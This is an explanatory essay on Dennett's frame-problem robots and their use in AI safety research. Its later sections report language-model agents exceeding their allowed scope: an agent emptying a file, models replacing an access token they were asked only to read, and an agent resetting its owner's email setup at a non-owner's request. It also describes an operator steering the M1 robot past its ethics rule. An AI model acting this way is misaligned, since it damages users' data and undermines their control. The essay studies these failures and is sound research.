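Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, call the design of the parable's robot "absurd" because it works through a long list one item at a time. Like a search engine, a program with a suitably ordered store can find any one of a billion items quickly, in about 30 comparisons.

Dennett would probably agree about the design. He wrote that whatever people do when they plan, it "had better not" consist of thousands of tests in a row. The more important part of Shanahan and Baars's paper is their alternative, which comes from Baars's theory of consciousness. Many specialist processes run at the same time, each detecting one kind of thing, and compete for access to a global workspace. Each process rates the importance of its own finding, and the finding with the highest rating is broadcast to all the others. No central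 process has to search for what is relevant.

Shanahan and Baars support this with computer models of analogical reasoning, in which people draw on knowledge from apparently unrelated fields. In one model, a separate matcher compares the current problem with each stored case. With enough parallel hardware, the time this takes depends on the size of the cases, not their number.

The blog Conscious Entities applies the proposal to the bomb example. The robot would need a module for noticing that the bomb is coming too, but countless other modules, such as one for the number of wheel rotations, would be signalling at the same time and would drown it out. If the designers kept only the relevant modules, or had the workspace accept only relevant signals, they would again face the original problem of determining what is relevant.

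The objection is right that the proposal needs a great many modules, but important findings won't necessarily be lost among trivial ones. If each module rates its finding by expected loss, the bomb ranks far above the wheels, and running the modules in parallel removes the delay that made this ranking useless to R1D1. The proposal still doesn't explain how each module comes to give the right score, or how the robot comes to have a module for a danger that nobody foresaw.

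### Language models

Unlike R1D1, a large language model learns from text which things tend to matter together, rather than deducing theorems from a list of axioms. This difference doesn't necessarily remove the wide problem, and some philosophers have argued that the problem arises for neural networks too. Oka (2025) tried to test this directly in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*.

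Oka cites Dennett's bomb robot as background for a test in which the model plays a city guide. The model receives ten facts about the city, including that an old café stands on the street, children are playing in the square, an apartment building could collapse at any moment, and mimosa is in bloom in the park. A user wants to go to the library, and the model has to identify which facts affect the route and which it can ignore, then suggest a route. The prompt adds that the path near the café has closed and that the user also wants to take a train to a museum. Unlike Dennett's parable, the test involves no robot or deadline.

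Oka ran 12 models and a copy of Phi 3 stored at lower numerical precision, five times each. Each answer could earn up to 10 points on each of six criteria, including selecting relevant information and adaptability, for a maximum of 60.

| Model | Mean score out of 60 | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 53.6 | 52–56 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 47.0 | 43–49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 | 40–49 |
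| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 38–44 |
| Phi 3 | 28.0 | 28–28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 | 20–33 |
| Phi 3, lower precision | 19.0 | 19–19 |
| TinyLlama v0.2 | 10.0 | 10–10 |
| TinyLlama v1.0 | 10.0 | 10–10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.4 | 0–11 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.6 | 0–13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 1.8 | 0–5 |
| Phi 1 | 0.0 | 0–0 |

Oka concludes that some models may be acquiring the capacities needed to give meaningful and stable responses to the problem. The scores are weak evidence even for this cautious conclusion. ChatGPT 4o marked all the answers, including its own, although Oka hid the models' names. Phi 3 and TinyLlama gave identical answers every time, so each model's five trials amount to one. The prompt doesn't say where the library is, so it is hard to see how anyone could judge the best route. The open models were also very small, with under four billion parameters, so the gap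 between them and the commercial models may mostly reflect size.

The prompt also lists ten candidate facts, so the model only has to sort them. The hardest part of the wide problem is finding those facts without a list. R1 would have had little trouble if someone had given it ten facts, including the bomb, and asked which ones mattered. A better test would ask only for a route and see whether the model checks if the library is open.

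OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released much stronger models, so the scores show what models could do in early 2025, not what they can do now. Ordinary use is probably better evidence than the test. People give language models untidy requests without listing the relevant facts, and often get answers that are to the point.

Oka's test also couldn't detect a model that behaved like R2D1, which was still reasoning when the bomb went off. Nothing happened in the city while a model was thinking, and the commercial models had no limit on the length of their answers. ChatGPT o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 6.6 points more than ChatGPT 4o, which doesn't. The extra reasoning may explain the difference, and the time it took didn't count against the model. To test for R2D1's fault, a researcher would have to put a model in a situation that gets worse while it deliberates,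 and measure when it acts.

### Cognitive wheels

Dennett doubts that a robot that saved its battery every time would show how people solve such problems. Wheels work well for getting around, but animals don't have them, apart from some microscopic creatures with rotating tails, so someone who studied cars to learn how animals move would be misled. Dennett calls a design in a theory of mind a cognitive wheel if it is "profoundly unbiological", however well it works.

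Dennett is most suspicious of circumscription. He finds it hard to imagine that its detailed procedures have any counterpart in the brain. Without them, the theory says only that people jump to conclusions and ignore things, "and we already know we do that". He makes a related complaint that programs relying on stereotyped situations do well until something unusual happens, and then behave like insects following a fixed routine until a designer patches them. Wheeler's cricket is therefore discouraging on Dennett's view, though encouraging on Wheeler's.

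Dennett thinks a computer model can have value even if some of its parts are unbiological. Every computer model has such parts at some level, and it can still resemble human thought at a higher one. He also takes seriously a defence he attributes to McCarthy, that formal work can clarify what any reasoner, brain or machine, has to achieve. Reiter's axioms do this well by specifying exactly what has to be true of the bomb after the wagon moves. They are useful for this purpose even if people have no such axioms in their heads.

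Language models are obvious candidates for the label "cognitive wheel" because they learn mainly by predicting text, which is not how a child learns that things on a wagon move with it. They may still pick out what is relevant in something like the way people do, but a score on a test like Oka's can't show whether they do, since a cognitive wheel could earn the same score.

Shanahan and Baars have a better claim to be describing people, because they cite brain imaging. In one study they cite, written words activated only visual word areas when people weren't aware of seeing them, but much wider regions when they were. This fits the idea that the brain broadcasts what reaches consciousness, but it doesn't show how the brain chooses the right thing to broadcast, which is what R1 needed.

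## How is the parable used in AI safety?

### A robot with one rule

Proposals for ethical robots often start from a question that someone has already posed, such as whether a soldier is surrendering. Briggs (2012), in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, uses Dennett's robots to argue that this skips a hard part, because even a perfect ethical reasoner is useless if the robot doesn't notice that its next action raises an ethical question.

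Briggs isolates the difficulty by imagining M1, a robot with very simple ethics. M1 works in a room of towers built from coloured soda cans, and its only rule is that knocking down a tower that doesn't belong to its operator is unethical. It knows who owns each tower. The red one belongs to someone who isn't there, and the operator owns the rest.

When the operator tells M1 to knock down the red tower, it refuses. But M1 also obeys simple movement commands, so the operator can steer it until it faces the tower and then tell it to go straight. M1 drives into the tower because nobody gave it a rule connecting movement commands to its rule about towers. R1 likewise had no rule connecting the wagon's position to the bomb's.

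A programmer could easily add the missing rule that going straight with a tower directly ahead will destroy the tower. But the red tower might be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might topple into it. If M1 could also throw things, move towers or repaint them, its programmer would need many more rules. Briggs expects a robot with all these rules to end up like R1D1 and R2D1, with too many consequences to work through in time. His example is a robotic weapon that, while an enemy attacks, considers millions of ways its operators might be misusing it.

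M1 could seemingly avoid this paralysis, because its one rule specifies what to check. Before each move, it could predict the result and check whether the red tower would still be standing, without deducing anything about the walls. It would still need a good model of how cans topple. Checking would be much harder with a rule like "do no harm", which doesn't name an object.

Briggs considers two remedies from the roboticist Ronald Arkin. One lets an identified operator override the ethical controls, which gets the robot moving again but leaves the judgement to the operator. The other is a "guilt" counter that rises whenever the robot learns it has acted unethically, making it more cautious from then on. The robot doesn't have to understand what went wrong, but the counter can't prevent its first unethical act.

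### The vase and the footnote

A looser link to the frame problem comes from research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize its reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase.

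The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such possibility. A reward that mentions only the box gives no value to anything else in the room, so the robot may cause a lot of damage to save a little time. In a footnote, Amodei and colleagues write that this "seems related to the frame problem", which they describe as an obstacle to efficient specification in knowledge representation. This is a narrower problem than the one Dennett's robots illustrate.

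In both the frame problem and the problem of avoiding side effects, the designer can easily write down what should change, but the list of what stays the same is too long to write. The two problems need different solutions. The persistence default, which addresses the frame problem, is an assumption about what will happen. A robot can correctly assume that a vase stays intact unless something hits it, and still hit it. To protect the vase, the designer has to give the robot a preference for leaving things as they are.

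Amodei and colleagues point out several problems with the obvious way to prevent side effects, which is to penalise change. A robot that has to keep the room as it was will also resist changes made by people or by nature. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had stood still, but standing still can be harmful, for example when the robot is holding something heavy. The penalty also depends on how the robot describes the room, since a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing.

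### Inferring what to leave alone

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) make the analogy explicit. They note that people who verify software have to state the many quantities that a program does not change. They argue that rewards have a similar gap because designers usually say what to do but may forget to say what not to do. They call these missing parts the frame properties and try to infer them from the state of the room. People have already arranged the room to suit themselves, so its state is evidence of what they want.

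In their method, a person called Alice has been acting in the room for some time before the robot arrives and has left it in the state the robot sees, s₀. The robot assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases, but doesn't know the weights, θ. For any given weights, it can calculate how likely Alice was to leave the room like this:

- p(s₀ | θ) = the sum of p(history | θ) over every possible history that ends in s₀

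The robot looks for the weights that make s₀ most likely, starting from a mild assumption about which weights are plausible. It assumes that Alice nearly always takes the best action when the choice matters a lot and acts almost at random when it matters little. It then adds the inferred reward to the reward its designer specified and plans with the total.

An intact vase can be evidence that Alice minds breaking it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vase stands in her way and she would leave it intact 99% of the time if she minded breaking it, but 40% of the time if she didn't. The vase is then about two and a half times as likely to be intact if she minds. If it stood in a far corner, she would leave it intact 99% of the time either way, so the robot would learn nothing about whether she minds.

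Shah and colleagues compared their method with three others in small simulated rooms. One followed only the specified reward, and another penalised any change to the room's features. The third, relative reachability, penalised the robot for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing.

| Environment | Specified reward alone | Change penalty | Relative reachability | Inference from the room |
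|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, task unstated | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needing a battery, task stated | Succeeds | Partly succeeds | Partly succeeds | Succeeds |
| Train needing a battery, task unstated | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

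A robot with a simple penalty for change immediately breaks the toy train, because the train's position keeps changing as it runs round the track. In the apple and battery environments, the penalties discourage changes that people want. With the inference method, the robot instead infers that Alice wants apples picked, because there are two apples in a basket that started empty.

The method fails when the robot knows where Alice started and the vase is far from any route she would have taken. The robot then gives broken vases a weight near zero and walks through the vase on the way to its own goal. If it instead treats every starting point as equally likely, it considers routes on which Alice would have had to avoid the vase, and it leaves the vase intact.

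The method also depends on assumptions that Shah and colleagues call unrealistic, including that the robot knows exactly how the room works and that someone has chosen the right features by hand. A more fundamental limit is that the method would miss many things people want but have never had to protect. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but didn't put there, so the method would not infer that they want it.

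Since those two papers, researchers have tried other ways to decide which changes matter, such as asking users what is safe to change or protecting the robot's ability to do future tasks. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) traces the same concern from reinforcement learning to language-model agents, where researchers have mostly tested agents for the problem rather than trained them to avoid it.

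### Overlooked and unpenalised side effects

Moving the bomb and breaking the vase are both side effects in the ordinary sense, but the two robots have different faults. R1's goal is to save its battery, so it would have found another plan if it had predicted the effects of its plan perfectly. The robot with the box could predict exactly how the vase would shatter and still knock it over, because its reward doesn't depend on whether the vase breaks.

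The bomb is an overlooked side effect, one the agent failed to predict. The vase is an unpenalised side effect, a harm the agent may predict but that its objective does not count against it. M1's tower is an overlooked side effect like the bomb, because M1's one rule does count the tower.

Amodei and colleagues make a similar distinction when they classify accidents. They attribute the broken vase to a wrong objective, which causes harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". R1's accident belongs in their separate category for systems that have the right objective but poor beliefs. A better model of the world would therefore help R1, but it wouldn't stop the other robot from breaking vases, and might even help it find faster routes that break them.

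A designer who tries to fix the second fault also has to deal with the first, because an agent can avoid only the changes it predicts. None of these papers applies a change penalty to Dennett's wagon, but the wagon makes a simple illustration. Suppose R1 loses a point for each object it moves. If it pulls the wagon out, it moves the wagon, the battery and the bomb, and loses three points. If it lifts the battery off and carries it out, it loses one. The penalty favours lifting the battery, although nobody has programmed R1 to treat bombs as dangerous.

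R1 doesn't realise that the bomb will move, so it counts only two points for pulling the wagon. It would still choose to lift the battery if nothing else mattered, but suppose lifting takes extra effort worth 1.5 points.

| Plan | Objects that move | Objects R1 expects to move | Extra effort | True cost | Cost as R1 sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the wagon out | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Lift the battery off | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

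With the true costs, R1 would lift the battery and save it. With its own, it pulls the wagon and loses the battery. The penalty is the same in both cases, and only the prediction differs. (The penalty is also crude, since a brick on the wagon would count as much as the bomb.)

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) discuss this dependence on the model in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*. They define a side effect as any real-world change that a plan causes and the goal didn't explicitly call for, whether or not the planner's model predicts it. This definition covers both faults. They argue that the risk grows when a planner learns its model from data, because the person setting the goal may not know what the model contains, whereas someone who builds both has to think about it.

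Any penalty is less effective in two of the cases they list. In one, the model has no terms for an effect, so neither the designer nor the planner can refer to it directly. In the other, the model wrongly treats the effect as impossible, as R1's model does with the bomb. Telling R1 never to bring a bomb out of the room would not help, because R1 would conclude that its plan obeyed the rule.

In one example from Klassen and colleagues, a robot truck has to reach a factory but leaks oil on the way, and the oil blocks the path of a beaver and a raccoon. The planner's model includes facts about which squares are oily, so it can look for a plan that changes fewer facts or leaves the animals able to reach their goals. It finds one in which the truck cleans up a few squares. Klassen and colleagues put the facts about oil in by hand. They hope that learned models will be rich enough to include effects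 that the user never thought of, but the planner would still have to work out which effects people mind.

### What AI agents change without being asked

Language-model agents now edit files, send emails and change databases, and researchers have measured the side effects. The highest rates of side effects come from tests designed to provoke them. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used one model to make small changes to ordinary coding tasks until another model completed the task but also did some damage. Stronger agents then attempted 150 of these tasks and completed 95% of them on average, but only 37% without the damage. Because the tasks were selected for causing harm, these rates don't show how often agents do damage in everyday use.

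In one task, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and can be rerun without adding the same text twice. The agent's solution empties the source file with a command that does nothing else, so the loss is hard to call an overlooked side effect. The agent failed to treat the file as something to preserve.

The rate was lower in ordinary office tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. In one kind of task, the user asks the model to reply to a customer, and some models also comment on a linked internal ticket. Models made unauthorised changes in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. The rate was only 4.1% without ambiguous requests, for which any change made before asking a question counted as a violation.

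*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives the most direct evidence about frame properties. In matched tasks, removing the statement of what Claude Code was allowed to do raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. The agent respected the limits when told what they were but did not always infer them. The rate also depends heavily on the agent software and the model. In *SNARE* (2026), which also used scenarios built to provoke out-of-scope actions, it ranged from 4.8% to 57.2% across combinations of the two.

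Evidence from more ordinary work is less alarming. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did. The agent had gone beyond the request in 10.2% of these episodes, and this share was falling. Only 11 episodes (0.07%) involved damage that was hard to reverse. But developers can object only to what they notice, so the study would miss a file that an agent emptied without the developer noticing.

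Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, removed each piece of an agent's code change in turn and reran the tests to see whether it was needed. On one widely used set of tasks, about 11% of the pieces were unneeded, compared with about 14% for human developers. On a stricter check that also covered behaviour, agents did 4.5 percentage points worse than the developers. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) also found few unrequested changes in over 5,800 runs. In one exception, three of the four models tried to replace an access token they had only been asked to read.

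These studies count changes, so they don't show whether the agent overlooked a change or predicted it and went ahead. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that shows how the two can be hard to separate. A researcher who was not the agent's owner asked it to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it eventually reset its whole email setup, which its owner then had to reinstall.

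Shapira and colleagues compare this to the classical frame problem, saying that the agent failed to realise that its owner would lose the email setup too. But the agent had called the reset a "nuclear" option and asked the researcher to confirm it, so it evidently had some idea that the step was drastic. It more clearly failed to predict that the secret would survive the reset, which affected only the local setup and left the email in the mailbox on the provider's website.

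*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a gap that looks more like R1's. Models recognised over 98% of risky actions when asked about short descriptions of them, but behaved safely less than 26% of the time when they had to act in the same situations. The 98% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because every action described was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The models tested are also old now.

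A simple safety reminder raised one model's safe rate from 15.6% to 69.2%. The reminder may have led the model to use information it already had, which would have helped R1, or it may have supplied the information that safety mattered, which would have helped protect the vase. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic found that its models tended to discount evidence that their surroundings were real. This resembles R1's failure to use its information about the bomb, although Anthropic does not make the comparison.

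The people who write tests can leave out frame properties too. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), three models caused damage in 20 runs of one task, and 18 of those runs passed the task's checks. The checks covered only the fields named in the goal, but the agents had changed others, such as a description or a work note. If a developer used checks like these as a training reward, the model would not be penalised for this damage.

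Kovalenko and Redchych propose a remedy that recalls the narrow frame problem. Each tool in their simulated office has a declaration of whether it reads, writes or destroys something, and which records it touches. A program can then check whether an agent asked before doing anything irreversible, without a separate list of forbidden changes for each task. Small models trained in this office learned to be careful with its tools, but this carried over only partly to new tools. The declarations can also omit effects. For example, the declaration for a tool that moves meetings might include the calendar entry but not the emails that the calendar then sends to everyone invited.
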